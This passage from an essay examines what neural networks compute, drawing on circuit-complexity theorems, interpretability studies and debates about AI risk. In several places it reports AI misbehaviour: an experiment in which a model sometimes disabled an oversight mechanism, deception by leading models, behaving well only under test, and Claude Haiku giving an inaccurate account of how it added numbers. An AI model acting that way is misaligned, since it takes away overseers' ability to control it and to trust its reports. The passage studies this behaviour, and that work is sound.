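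We also know in advance that the submarine carries missiles, so the analogy won't persuade someone who doubts that AI has anything comparable. And a submarine is dangerous because a crew operates it on a government's orders, so it is a better illustration of misuse than of a machine that escapes human control.

Alexander's positive case starts with an imagined formula that recommends parole decisions from the seriousness of the crime and the offender's age and race. The formula could seriously harm the people it is used on, but it will never become superintelligent. DeepMind's AlphaZero is different because the same learning method mastered Go, chess and shogi. Alexander expects methods to become more general still, and worries that they will learn to do things nobody expected or wanted. This is a prediction about the direction of research, and the submarine example isn't evidence for or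 against it.

### Mechanical descriptions in safety research

Some people describe neural networks in plain mechanical terms because they think this makes the dangers easier to understand. Bender and colleagues, who called language models stochastic parrots, were mainly warning about harm. Others use the same kind of description for the more drastic risks that Yudkowsky and Soares discuss.

Davis (2024) calls neural networks "multi-layer parameterized graphical function approximators" in *"Deep Learning" Is Function Approximation*. Davis chose the clumsy name because words like "training" suggest a wild animal that might turn on its owner, whereas the textbooks describe a way to fit a curve to data. Davis's example is a 2013 system that learned to play Atari games. An older method, Q-learning, keeps a table of how many points to expect from each move in each situation. This is practical on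 a small grid, but positions and speeds in Pong vary continuously, so almost no situation occurs twice and the table is useless. The researchers replaced the table with a neural network, which could estimate the value of a move in a new situation from similar ones.

Davis doesn't conclude that such systems are safe. Suppose someone builds a system that learns which actions increase the balance of a bank account, and then searches for the best ones. If theft and fraud increase the balance, the system will tend to choose them. This would happen because its builders chose the wrong thing to maximise, even if the network made no errors and contained no hidden agent with plans of its own. A more careful design might avoid this, but Davis worries that less careful and more powerful designs could win out.

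On this account, the danger is most likely to come from systems that people deliberately build to pursue goals, with neural networks as components. Davis finds it less likely that training will produce a hidden agent inside a network, but doesn't rule it out. Calling the network a function approximator can't rule it out either, because the term doesn't specify how the network computes the function.

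The security researcher Halvar Flake makes a similar proposal about language in the blog post *A non-anthropomorphized view of LLMs*. According to Goedecke's summary in *Why we should anthropomorphize LLMs*, Flake thinks we should talk about models "generating undesirable sequences" instead of having "misaligned values". Safety then becomes a question of how probable harmful sequences are. The probability of any one sequence is easy to calculate by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens, but there are far too many possible sequences for anyone to list the harmful ones and add up their probabilities.

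This description shows that a model can be a hazard without wanting anything. If one run in a million produces a harmful command, and people run the model a billion times a day with access to their computers, it will produce about 1,000 harmful commands a day. But the description gives no convenient way to say what the harmful sequences have in common. The sentence "The model behaves well when it detects a test" summarises a pattern across a huge number of sequences, and a developer can use it to decide what to check next. Goedecke agrees with Flake that language models are functions from text to text, and that brains are more complex and harder to predict, but still defends describing the models in human terms.

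Summerfield and colleagues, who work at the UK's AI Security Institute, want researchers to be more careful with such terms because they take the risks seriously. They compare research on whether AI systems "scheme", or covertly pursue goals their developers don't want, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language. The psychologist Herbert Terrace hoped that his chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, would learn to use sentences, but Nim's longest "sentence" was 16 signs that repeatedly asked for an orange. When Terrace reviewed the videos, he found that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it.

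One experiment they discuss raises a similar doubt. Researchers told a model to achieve its goal "at all costs" and that nothing else mattered. The model then encountered information that its developers wanted something different, and it sometimes disabled an oversight mechanism. This might show a tendency to scheme or just to take emphatic instructions literally. Repeating the test without those instructions would help to tell which. Either result would matter for safety, since a model shouldn't switch off its oversight because a user wrote "at all costs", but the remedies would be different.

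Thinking of AI in less human terms doesn't always make it safer. *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research* (2025) argues that comparisons with people may be holding back the development of language models. One assumption it questions is that models have to reason in ordinary language. Developers who dropped this assumption might get better models, but their reasoning would be harder for people to check.

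### AI as normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think catastrophe is unlikely, but not because of any limit on what neural networks can do. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they accept that AI's capabilities are likely to keep increasing indefinitely. By "normal" they mean that AI is like electricity or the internet, which transformed society but remained tools under human control.

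Narayanan and Kapoor divide the route to catastrophe into two steps. Greater capability might give AI systems more power, and that power might then cause people to lose control. Those who fear superintelligence tend to think nobody can prevent the first step, so they try to ensure that powerful systems will act in people's interests. Narayanan and Kapoor think it is better to keep capable systems from gaining that much power.

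They think this is feasible partly because organisations adopt technology slowly, especially where mistakes have serious consequences. They looked at about 50 uses of software that makes decisions about people based on predictions, such as whether someone will commit a crime. Most used statistical methods that were decades old, and none used transformers. Complex models can fail in ways that are hard to spot. A tool from the company Epic for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, did well in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. Believers in the deflationary view expect networks to learn superficial patterns like this one, and here that is a reason for hospitals to be cautious rather than to think the software harmless.

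Narayanan and Kapoor argue that even outside such areas, people need time to change how they work. Electricity took about 40 years to raise productivity much, because factory owners had to redesign their factories around it. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Use has grown a lot since then, so their argument now depends more on how much responsibility people give these systems than on how many people use them.

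Narayanan and Kapoor also think there are many ways to control a capable system. Its operators can give it access only to what it needs for its task, monitor what it does, and install automatic cut-offs. Narayanan and Kapoor put less faith in training a model to refuse harmful requests, because the harm often can't be detected from the request alone. Someone planning a phishing attack might ask the model to find public information about an employee and then to write a persuasive email. Each request is harmless by itself, and only the attacker's own program combines them into an attack. Email filters and secure browsers can still stop the attack. The example also shows why studying a model in isolation can't reveal all its dangers.

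Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI system works against its developers' or users' intentions on a disastrous scale, a speculative risk. They mean that the true risk may be zero and that further research could show whether it is. In the classic example, an AI with the goal of making paperclips takes over the world's resources to make more of them. They reply that nobody would give such a system that much power. They argue that a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible might steal them or ignore traffic laws, and that its owners would shut it down long before anyone put it in charge of anything important.

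This argument is convincing for systems that are too literal-minded, since they would fail early tests, but less so for a system that behaves well during tests and badly afterwards. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that leading models have already shown some deception, but they regard it as an engineering problem. Developers can examine a model's internals, use other AI systems to detect deception, and add defences outside the model. How much these measures help depends on how well developers can read those internals and on whether companies wait for good evidence before giving AI systems more power.

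The AI Futures Project, which forecasts the development of AI, disputes most of this in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. It argues that advanced AI would spread quickly, that the supposed speed limits on progress aren't strict, that superintelligence is a meaningful possibility, and that control without alignment isn't enough. Agreeing on every equation in a transformer wouldn't settle any of these questions.

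Narayanan and Kapoor give a lower estimate of the danger, but they still think governments should act. Their essay leaves out military AI, and they expect ordinary uses of AI to worsen problems such as inequality, discrimination and mass surveillance. In a 2026 follow-up, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, they urge governments to invest heavily in resilience, meaning defences spread across society. They warn that governments may otherwise have to restrict who can obtain powerful AI, which they think would be more burdensome and less effective.

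## What layers of weighted sums and thresholds can compute

Many of the arguments so far assume that weighted sums and thresholds limit what a neural network can do. Such arguments need a proof that no arrangement of these operations can perform a given task, and they usually lack one. The question is partly mathematical, and the best place to look for such a proof is in the many theorems about what these networks can compute.

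### Universal approximation

The best-known theorem points the other way. Mathematicians proved several versions of the *universal approximation theorem* around 1989. It concerns networks with a single layer of hidden units. Take any continuous function g (one without sudden jumps) and any bounded range of inputs, including its end points. For any margin of error ε, however small, some network of this kind satisfies

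|g(x) − Σᵢ aᵢ f(wᵢ·x + bᵢ)| < ε

for every x in the range. The aᵢ are the weights of the output unit, and the activation function f can be a step, a sigmoid, ReLU or almost anything else that isn't a polynomial.

For example, nine threshold units can approximate x² for x between 0 and 1. Their thresholds are √0.1, √0.2 and so on up to √0.9, and the output is 0.05 plus 0.1 for each unit that is on. At x = 0.6, three units are on, so the output is 0.35, while the correct answer is 0.36. The error is never more than 0.05 in this range, and using more units would make it smaller.

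The same network is inaccurate outside the range. At x = 3 all nine units are on, so it outputs 0.95 instead of 9. The theorem doesn't cover such inputs. It also doesn't limit the number of units. If a function has ten inputs and we cut the range of each into ten intervals, there are ten billion combinations to cover. Some functions have enough structure for a small network, but the theorem doesn't identify them. It guarantees that suitable weights exist but doesn't provide a way to find them.

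A lookup table is universal in much the same sense, since a big enough table can approximate any continuous function on a bounded range. So although the theorem refutes the claim that some functions are too complicated for weighted sums and thresholds to represent, it gives us no reason to think that a network does better than Blockhead. It is more useful to ask what a network of reasonable size can compute as its input gets longer.

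### Threshold circuits

Theorists study this question with *threshold circuits*, networks of logic gates that each output 1 when enough of their inputs are 1. In Merrill and Sabharwal's version, some gates test whether at least k of their inputs are 1, and others test whether at most k are. The *size* of a circuit is its number of gates, and its *depth* is the length of the longest path from an input to the output, which is roughly its number of layers.

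A circuit takes a fixed number of inputs, so solving a problem for inputs of every length n requires a family of circuits, one for each n. The class *TC0* contains the problems that such a family can solve if its circuits have the same depth for every n and their size grows no faster than some polynomial, such as n³. (For n = 100, n³ is a million, while 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰.) A simple program must also be able to generate the circuits, because otherwise their wiring could encode the answers to problems that no program can solve. TC0 includes multiplying and dividing whole numbers and sorting a list.

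Parity is another problem in TC0. The output should be 1 if an odd number of the input bits are 1, so XOR is the two-bit case. For three bits, three gates and a majority vote are enough:

| Number of 1s | At least 1? | At most 1? | At least 3? | Output (at least two yes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The "at most" gate serves the same purpose as a negative weight in the XOR network. For 100 bits, we can use an "at least k" gate and an "at most k" gate for each odd k from 1 to 99, which makes 100 gates. If the number of 1s is odd, 51 of them are on, and if it is even, only 50 are. One more gate, which turns on when at least 51 of the others are on, therefore detects an odd number of 1s. The circuit has 101 gates but still only two layers.

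Threshold gates can do this because they can count. A family of circuits with constant depth and polynomial size that uses only AND, OR and NOT gates can compute neither parity nor a majority vote. Theorists call this weaker class *AC0*, and it is one of the few kinds of circuit they have proved can't do something simple.

### A transformer as a threshold circuit

Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proved the most exact version of the claim that neural networks are only weighted sums with thresholds. If a transformer has a fixed number of layers and stores every intermediate number in at most c·log n bits, where n is the number of input tokens and c is a constant, then a family of threshold circuits with constant depth and polynomial size computes the same output. The computation that produces one token is therefore in TC0, the class of problems that such circuits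 can solve. Threshold gates, which count how many of their inputs are on, can compute even the exponentials in softmax and the products of queries and keys.

The proof replaces each part of the transformer with a small circuit and then connects the circuits. A number with c·log n bits has at most nᶜ possible values. With n = 1,024 and c = 1, for example, it has 10 bits and 1,024 possible values, and a pair of such numbers has about a million. Any function of a few of these numbers, such as a product or an exponential, therefore fits in a table of polynomial size, and a circuit can look up an entry in a few layers.

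Attention is harder because it has to add up numbers from all n positions, and a table with an entry for every combination would be far too large. Kolaitis and Sengupta point out that the proof needs threshold gates for this step. These gates can add n numbers in constant depth because they can count the 1s in each column of digits. The circuits for different positions run in parallel, so they add to the size but not to the depth. The total depth is the number of transformer layers times a constant.

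This ceiling depends on the assumption about precision. Real models use 16 or 32 bits per number however long the text is. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proves that the ceiling drops to AC0 if the number of bits stays fixed while n grows without limit. Such a transformer can't spread its attention evenly over a very long text, because 1/n eventually becomes too small to store. But 32 bits are more than log₂ n for any text with fewer than about four billion tokens, so logarithmic precision seems a fair model for the text lengths people use.

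The upper limit is also close to what transformers can compute. Li and colleagues showed that log-precision transformers can compute everything in TC0 if their vectors can grow with the length of the input. Merrill and Sabharwal add that a transformer can carry out any TC0 circuit described in its input.

### What one pass cannot do

Suppose a transformer is given a list of the direct rail links between towns and must determine whether one can travel from A to B. Theorists call this problem *graph connectivity*. A natural method is to find which towns are one link apart, then combine these results to find those up to two links apart, then four, then eight. For n towns this takes about log₂ n rounds, and each round takes some layers. A transformer with a fixed number of layers will therefore run out of layers before finishing if the map is big enough.

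This shows only that one method fails, and there might be a shortcut nobody has thought of. The argument against a shortcut uses the class *L*, the problems a computer can solve with working memory that grows only like log n. Every problem in TC0 is also in L. Connectivity is *L-complete*, which means that you can easily translate any problem in L into a question about a rail map. If threshold circuits of constant depth could solve connectivity, they could solve everything in L, and TC0 and L would be the same class. Most theorists expect the two classes to be different, but nobody has proved it.

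Other limits rest on similar assumptions. Systems of linear equations cannot always be solved in one pass if TC0 is smaller than *P*, the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time. The limit for one problem on Merrill and Sabharwal's list, general planning, needs no assumption. The problem is to decide whether any sequence of permitted actions leads from a given start to a given goal. This can require a polynomial amount of memory, and a classic theorem shows that logarithmic memory is not always enough for such problems.

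These are limits on solving a problem perfectly for inputs of every length. They leave open how well a transformer does on small inputs, or on most large ones. In a later paper, Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, worked out how many layers are enough. With 32 layers, a transformer can solve connectivity for maps with up to 128 towns. With 80 layers, as in Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, it can handle up to 2.1 billion. Those figures come to two extra layers each time the map doubles in size, so a modest number of layers goes a long way. (They describe a transformer with ideal weights and slightly idealised attention, and a trained model may do much worse.)

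The limit comes from the small number of layers, not from the operations. Threshold circuits of polynomial size can solve every problem in P if their depth may grow with n. Developers chose an architecture with few sequential steps so that a computer could process all the tokens of a training text at once, which makes training on trillions of tokens practical. Merrill and Sabharwal suggest that any design equally easy to run in parallel will have similar limits. They also mention, without evidence, that the limits might help the network learn.

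### Whether the assumption is still unproved

In August 2026, Kolaitis and Sengupta listed whether TC0 equals P as an open question. AI models have since settled several famous problems in the same field, so its status may have changed.

In October, OpenAI released proofs of the Unique Games Conjecture and of L = BPL, which means that randomness adds no power to computation with very little memory. The L = BPL proof does not address how L compares with TC0. The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson (2026) noted that the release did not include a proof of P ≠ NP or of another long-sought result about the limits of circuits, "surely not for lack of trying".

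Anthropic proved in November that VP ≠ VNP, as Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) explains. The proof shows that circuits that add and multiply need more than polynomially many steps to compute the permanent, a quantity calculated from a table of numbers. These circuits can't apply thresholds, so the result doesn't carry over to TC0. According to Infobae's *Una IA de OpenAI resolvió sin darse cuenta un problema de informática* (2026), an OpenAI paper from the same day contained the first proof that some explicit problem needs a number of ordinary logic gates that grows faster than the input. The problem was to check whether all the items in a list are different. A threshold circuit can do this in a few layers by comparing all pairs at once, so this problem can't separate TC0 from L or P.

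TC0 ≠ L therefore still appears to be unproved in early December 2026. Even for circuits with only two layers, the proved limits are weak. Chen, Tal and Wang (2026), in *Super-quadratic Lower Bounds for Depth-2 Linear Threshold Circuits*, note that for the past decade the best limits ruled out only circuits with fewer than about n² gates. Lance Fortnow, in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), advises readers not to expect an AI solution soon to P versus NP, a different question.

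It would be very surprising if TC0 and L were equal, because a few layers of threshold gates could then replace many computations that seem to need sequential steps. I would treat the limit on one pass as real, though for connectivity it is well supported but unproven.

### Writing and rereading

All of this applies to a model that answers immediately. With a chain of thought, each run of the network can use what earlier runs wrote. In the rail problem, the model could write down A, then add towns one at a time, each linked to a town already on the list, until it reaches B or can't add any more. Each step is easy, and the number of steps can grow with the map even though the number of layers is fixed.

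How much this helps depends on how many steps the model writes.

Suppose a transformer writes only logarithmically many notes before it answers. For an input of a million tokens, log₂ n is about 20. If the transformer writes 20 notes and each is 0 or 1, there are only about a million possible sequences, so a circuit can have a separate part for each. Each part checks, for all 20 notes at once, whether the transformer would have written that note after the ones before it. Exactly one sequence passes, and the circuit outputs the answer that goes with it. The circuit is much larger than before but hardly deeper, so the result is still in TC0. The same argument works for any fixed vocabulary.

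**Linearly many steps.** Suppose a ball is under one of five cups and a text lists n shuffles of the cups. A model can write down where the ball is after each shuffle, using only its previous note and the next shuffle. Without notes, no fixed number of layers is enough for every n if, as theorists believe, TC0 is smaller than *NC1*, the class of problems that circuits with two-input gates can solve with a depth proportional to log n. For problems of this kind, Merrill and Sabharwal estimate that a model without notes can track about 107 shuffles with 32 layers and 440,000 with 80. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) proved that a number of notes proportional to the number of steps is enough for any process with a fixed number of states.

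**Polynomially many steps.** The same paper shows that with this many steps, the model can solve all the problems in P and no others. It can't solve problems outside P because each run takes polynomial time and there are polynomially many runs. To show that it can solve every problem in P, Merrill and Sabharwal had it imitate a *Turing machine*, the standard mathematical model of a computer. A Turing machine has a tape divided into squares and a head that reads one square at a time, writes a symbol on it and moves left or right according to fixed rules.

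The transformer has no tape, so it writes a log of the machine's steps. Suppose the machine starts on square 0, writes *a* and moves right, writes *b* on square 1 and moves right, then writes *c* on square 2 and moves left. To find the symbol now under the head, the transformer adds up the moves (1 + 1 − 1 = 1) and looks up what the machine last wrote on square 1, which is *b*.

Attention computes averages, not sums, so after three moves it gets 1/3 instead of 1. After the first move, when the head was also on square 1, the average was 1/1. The transformer has to recognise that 1/3 and 1/1 stand for the same square. Merrill and Sabharwal solve this by pairing each average x/i with 1/i, where x is the square and i is the number of moves, and forming the vector

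(x/i, 1/i, −x/i, −1/i)

They then rescale this vector to length 1, roughly as the normalisation step in a real transformer does. The factor 1/i cancels, so the result depends only on x. The dot product of two such vectors is 1 if the squares are the same and less than 1 if they differ. For squares 1 and 2, it is about 0.95. The right entry in the log therefore gets the highest score, which allows attention to find it. A machine made of weighted averages can run any program by averaging over its own log in this way.

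A transformer with no limit on the length of its log can imitate any Turing machine for as long as the machine runs, so it can compute anything a computer can.

The results don't all make the same assumptions:

| Steps written for an input of length n | What the model can compute | Main idealisations |
|---|---|---|
| None | At most TC0 | About log n bits per number |
| About log n | At most TC0 | About log n bits per number |
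| About n | Any process with a fixed number of states; nothing that needs much more than n² time | Attention shared equally among the top-scoring tokens; modified normalisation; bits grow with the log of the total length |
| Polynomial in n | Exactly P | The same as for about n steps |
| Unlimited | Anything a computer can | Unlimited context; bits grow with its length |

Ordinary softmax gives every token some weight, so it can only approximate the kind of attention that Merrill and Sabharwal use. For unlimited steps, Kolaitis and Sengupta report a proof that works with ordinary softmax. Li and colleagues show that, using only a fixed number of bits, a transformer can carry out any circuit of T gates in T steps by writing the value of one gate at each step. But their result allows different weights for every input length, which no real model does.

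In practice, the context window is also finite, as the Markov-kernel argument emphasises, but the amount of computation is a more serious obstacle. For an input of 10,000 tokens, n² steps would mean running a large network 100 million times. Mistakes also accumulate over long chains. The class P covers practically everything that people use ordinary computers for, so the number of steps a model can feasibly run without mistakes will usually limit it long before the mathematical limits on what it can compute.

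### What training finds

The theorists choose the weights in these proofs by hand. Gradient descent might never find them, just as it sometimes fails to find weights for XOR. Imitating a Turing machine also isn't very impressive, since some extremely simple systems can do it.

Experiments on small transformers suggest that the theoretical limits hold in practice. Li and colleagues trained transformers on four tasks, using large amounts of artificial data. One task, adding numbers and keeping the remainder, is in TC0 and includes parity, which a single layer could learn without a chain of thought. The other three, which included combining shuffles and working out the output of a circuit, probably lie outside TC0. Transformers needed only a few layers for these when they used a chain of thought, but without one they needed many layers or failed. Merrill and Sabharwal found in 2025 that the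 depth transformers needed to learn hard problems with a fixed number of states closely matched the depth their theory predicted.

In *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization*, Huang, Wen and colleagues (2025) proved that a one-layer transformer trained by gradient descent learns to solve problems like the one with the cups by writing down each step. They describe this as the first such guarantee for a problem beyond TC0, assuming TC0 and NC1 are different. The setting is very simple, since the model has only one layer and learns from worked solutions to artificial puzzles.

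How well the learned method works on longer problems depends on the puzzle. On a dial with six positions, only one turn moves the dial from position 2 to position 5, but with the cups, 24 of the 120 possible shuffles move the ball from cup 2 to cup 5. Huang and colleagues proved that in puzzles like the dial, the transformer learns to focus its attention sharply on the relevant step and can then solve much longer problems than it trained on. With the cups, similar-looking steps draw some of its attention away, and it can solve problems only a few times longer than those it trained on.

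They then trained the model on its own solutions. After each round of training on problems of one length, it could solve problems twice as long, until it reached the maximum length in their setting. So weights that solve the long problems existed all along, but training on short examples had not found them. A model can therefore fail on problems that its architecture is able to solve, and a theorem about what the architecture can express doesn't show that a particular model will solve them.

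The use of weighted sums and thresholds is a good argument for a limit on what a model can compute when it must answer without writing out intermediate steps and its input is large compared with its depth. If the model can write out its steps and reread them, an argument that it is limited has to be based on the weights that training produced.

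## What training builds inside a network

A transformer that could in principle run any program might still learn only a huge collection of surface statistics. Researchers in *mechanistic interpretability* try to settle this by working out which computations a trained network has learned. They have made the most progress with very small networks.

### Addition on a circle

Modular addition means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after dividing by a fixed number. Clocks do this with 12, so five hours after 10 o'clock is 3 o'clock. Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to do modular addition using 113 as the fixed number (*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, 2023). The network received the numbers as arbitrary symbols, so nothing in its input indicated that 20 comes after 19.

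The network trained on about 3,800 of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers, or 30%. It soon gave the right answer for all of these but did badly on the rest, as a lookup table would. After about 10,000 passes through the training pairs, its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed jump *grokking*.

The network had learned to turn numbers into angles. If the fixed number were 5 instead of 113, 3 + 4 should give 2, and each number n would stand for an angle of 72n°, since 72° is a fifth of a circle. Then 3 is 216° and 4 is 288°. They add up to 504°, and removing a full turn of 360° leaves 144°, the angle for 2, just as removing 5 from 7 leaves 2.

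The network works with the cosine and sine of each angle. These are about −0.81 and −0.59 for 216°, and 0.31 and −0.95 for 288°. Two schoolbook identities give the cosine and sine of the combined angle:

cos(504°) = (−0.81 × 0.31) − (−0.59 × −0.95) ≈ −0.81

sin(504°) = (−0.59 × 0.31) + (−0.81 × −0.95) ≈ 0.59

A weighted sum with fixed weights can't multiply two inputs together, but attention and the ReLU units can approximate the products. The last step is a plain weighted sum. For each possible answer c, the network multiplies the two results by cos(72c°) and sin(72c°) and adds them, which gives the cosine of the angle between the combined angle and c's own angle:

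| Possible answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | −0.81 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.31 | −0.81 |

The right answer gets the highest score. With 113 numbers on a single circle, neighbouring angles would be only about 3° apart, and the next-best answer would score 0.998. The network avoids near-ties by using five circles, on which neighbouring numbers are about 45°, 112°, 131°, 134° and 166° apart. If all five counted equally, the right answer would score 5 and the number next to it about −2.

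Nanda and colleagues tested this explanation by removing parts of the computation. Removing any one of the five frequencies (the step sizes) from the output made the network much worse. Removing everything else from the output made it slightly better, which suggests that the rest was mostly noise. They also removed only the ten components used in the explanation, a sine and a cosine for each frequency, from the units' activity. The network then did worse than guessing evenly among the 113 answers.

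The explanation also let the researchers follow the method as it formed. The network memorised the training pairs in the first 1,400 passes. Over the next 8,000, the circular method gradually took over, although the errors on new pairs hardly changed. The memorised answers faded and the test score jumped only after that. The cause seems to be *weight decay*, a common training setting that shrinks all weights slightly at every step and so favours solutions with small weights. The circular method needs smaller weights than memorising does. Without weight decay or something similar, the network never got past memorising.

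This is a clear counterexample to the idea that training can only fill in a table. The 3,800 memorised answers, a miniature Blockhead, contain nothing about the other 8,900 pairs, whereas the circular method works for all of them.

But it is an early result in a toy model. The task has an exact rule and the network has one layer, and Nanda and colleagues say the analysis still took a great deal of manual work. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reviews studies in which different training settings led networks to learn different circuits for the same sums. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) did find the circular method in an image generator that learned to add numbers shown as pictures.

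Networks that learned modular multiplication at first seemed to use a messier method. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that they turn multiplication into addition, as people once did with tables of logarithms. For example, when dividing by 5, 2³ leaves a remainder of 3 and 2² leaves 4. Multiplying 3 by 4 therefore becomes adding the exponents, which gives 2⁵. The remainders of powers of 2 repeat every four steps, so 2⁵ leaves the same remainder as 2¹, which is 2. Dividing 3 × 4 = 12 by 5 also leaves 2. The method looked messy because researchers were using a mathematical tool suited to addition. Failing to find a tidy procedure in a network is therefore only weak evidence that there isn't one.

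### The Othello board

In Othello, a player places a disc to trap a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. In 2022, Kenneth Li, David Bau, Martin Wattenberg and others trained a small language model on 20 million random games. Each game was only a list of the squares played, with no board, colours or rules. The model learned to predict the next move, and its top prediction was illegal only about once in 10,000 times. It did almost as well on games with an opening move that the researchers had left out of the training data, so it wasn't simply retrieving games.

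The legal moves depend on the colour of every disc, but the list doesn't include the colours. A disc may have changed colour several times since a player placed it. The question was whether the model kept track of the colours.

Li's team first used a *probe*, a small separate network trained to predict something from the main network's activity. The probe classified squares as empty, black or white from the trained model's activity with an error rate of 1.7%. The error rate was 26% with an untrained model, so most of the information came from the model's training rather than from the probe.

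A successful probe shows only a correlation. It might recover the colours from the model's activity even if nothing later in the model depends on them, just as one could work out the time of day from the shadows in a photograph taken for another reason. In an interview with Mounk, *David Bau on How—and Whether—Artificial Intelligence Thinks*, Bau distinguishes what information a network contains from what it uses that information for.

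To answer the second question, the team changed the model's activity partway through the computation so that the probe would read a different board, for example with one disc switched from white to black. If the model used the board, its predictions should change to the moves that are legal on the altered one, and they did. The change reduced the average difference between the predictions and those legal moves from 2.7 moves to about 0.1. This worked even for boards that can't arise in a real game and so couldn't have appeared in the training data.

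The original probe had to be fairly complicated, so it may have been working out part of the board itself instead of just extracting it from the network. Neel Nanda, Andrew Lee and Wattenberg removed most of that doubt in 2023 by showing that a plain weighted sum could recover the board if they labelled each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, rather than as black or white.

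Later work raised doubts about how coherent this internal board is. A 2024 analysis on the forum LessWrong concluded that the model works out the colours from a "bag of heuristics", many rules that each apply to a small part of the board, rather than from one general rule for flipping discs. Also in 2024, Keyon Vafa and colleagues devised a stricter test. If two different lists of moves lead to the same position, a model that tracks the position should allow the same continuations after both. An Othello model trained on random games did well on this test, but one trained on championship games did badly, although nearly all its moves were legal.

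Vafa's team also trained models on taxi routes through New York. The models gave almost perfect directions, but the street maps implied by their answers contained streets that don't exist. When the researchers closed 1% of the streets, accuracy fell from nearly 100% to 67%.

So a network can build and use an internal model of something it has never observed directly, and that model can have gaps that ordinary tests miss. A bag of heuristics does not amount to a grasp of the rules of Othello, but it goes beyond statistics about which moves tend to follow which, because the heuristics compute the colours of discs, which are not given in the input.

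### Inside a commercial language model

A language model has to handle far more than one game, and its individual units are hard to interpret because many respond to several unrelated things. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku by building an approximate copy in which 30 million *features* replaced the threshold-like units. Ideally, each feature corresponds to one recognisable thing, such as Texas or words that rhyme with "it". The researchers traced which features influenced which, then checked their conclusions by changing activity in the original model.

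"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the sentence "the capital of the state containing Dallas is". Haiku answers "Austin", and it appears to get there partly in two steps, by identifying the state as Texas and then recalling its capital. Features for Texas were active along the way, and replacing them with features for California changed the answer to "Sacramento". There was also evidence of a memorised shortcut working alongside the two-step route.

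**Rhymes.** Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Haiku continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before Haiku wrote the first word of the new line. Lindsey and colleagues had more or less expected it to choose a rhyme only when it reached the end of the line. When they suppressed "rabbit", the middle of the line changed as well as the end, so that it led naturally to "habit". In 25 other poems, they inserted "rabbit" or "green" as the planned word, and the line ended with that word 70% of the time. The model still writes one token at a time, but here the choice of an early token depends on a word that comes several tokens later. The researchers found such planning features in only about half the poems they examined, perhaps because their tools missed some or because the model doesn't always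 plan.

Haiku adds 36 and 59 using two routes at once. One estimates the sum at roughly 92. The other finds the last digit from a memorised table in which 6 and 9 give 5. If "roughly 92" means 88 to 97, the only number in that range ending in 5 is 95, the correct answer.

When the researchers asked Haiku how it got 95, it replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens, but it had not used that method. Lindsey and colleagues explain that the model learned to describe addition by imitating the explanations in its training text, and learned to add in a different way. The stochastic parrot view fits the model's description well, but does not fit how it adds.

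The memorised table entry for 6 and 9 is also active in text that doesn't look like a sum. One example is a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model has to predict the year. The first volume appeared in 1960, so the year is 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced the entry for 6 and 9 with the one for 9 and 9, the model predicted 1998. If the network had memorised the dates of citations as strings of text, the replacement should not have changed its prediction this way.

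**Line length.** The line-break study that Scott Alexander cited, from later in 2025, also examined Haiku. To keep text within a fixed width, the model has to learn how long each token is and keep a running count of characters. Suppose earlier lines are about 50 characters wide and the current one has reached 44. If the next word has eight letters, it won't fit, so the next token should be a line break.

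Attention performs the rotation that Alexander mentioned, which aligns the curve for the count with the curve for the line's width when the line is nearly full. Other parts of the model then compare the remaining space with the length of the next word. The researchers could also disrupt the count by inserting "@@", apparently because it marks the start of a section in some computer files and draws attention away from the real start of the line. The counting therefore relies partly on a superficial cue.

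Anthropic has since looked for intermediate steps in newer models with the Jacobian lens, which Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) describe in *Circuits Updates* as a way to read out the concepts at a model's intermediate layers. *Researchers Just Unlocked AI's Black Box*, from the investment newsletter Banyan Hill, gives one example. When Claude is asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, it answers eight, and "spider" appears inside the model even though the word is in neither the question nor the answer. When the researchers replaced "spider" with "ant", the answer changed to six.

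### Invented languages

In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) tested language models by their outputs. They described invented languages to the models and asked them to write in these languages without any examples of correct output. They designed the languages so that a correct answer would be very unlikely given the statistics of ordinary text. They ran each task 50 times per model on GPT-4o, OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Qwen3, testing Qwen3 both with and without a chain of thought.

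The simplest tasks used a list of letter pairs that are rare in English. In one, the prompt included the list but asked for an ordinary English story. In another, the prompt presented the pairs as the building blocks of a new language and asked for a story in that language. A model that only echoes its input should use the rare pairs about equally often in both. The table shows the median percentage of a story's letter pairs that came from the list, after the researchers removed any text surrounding the story.

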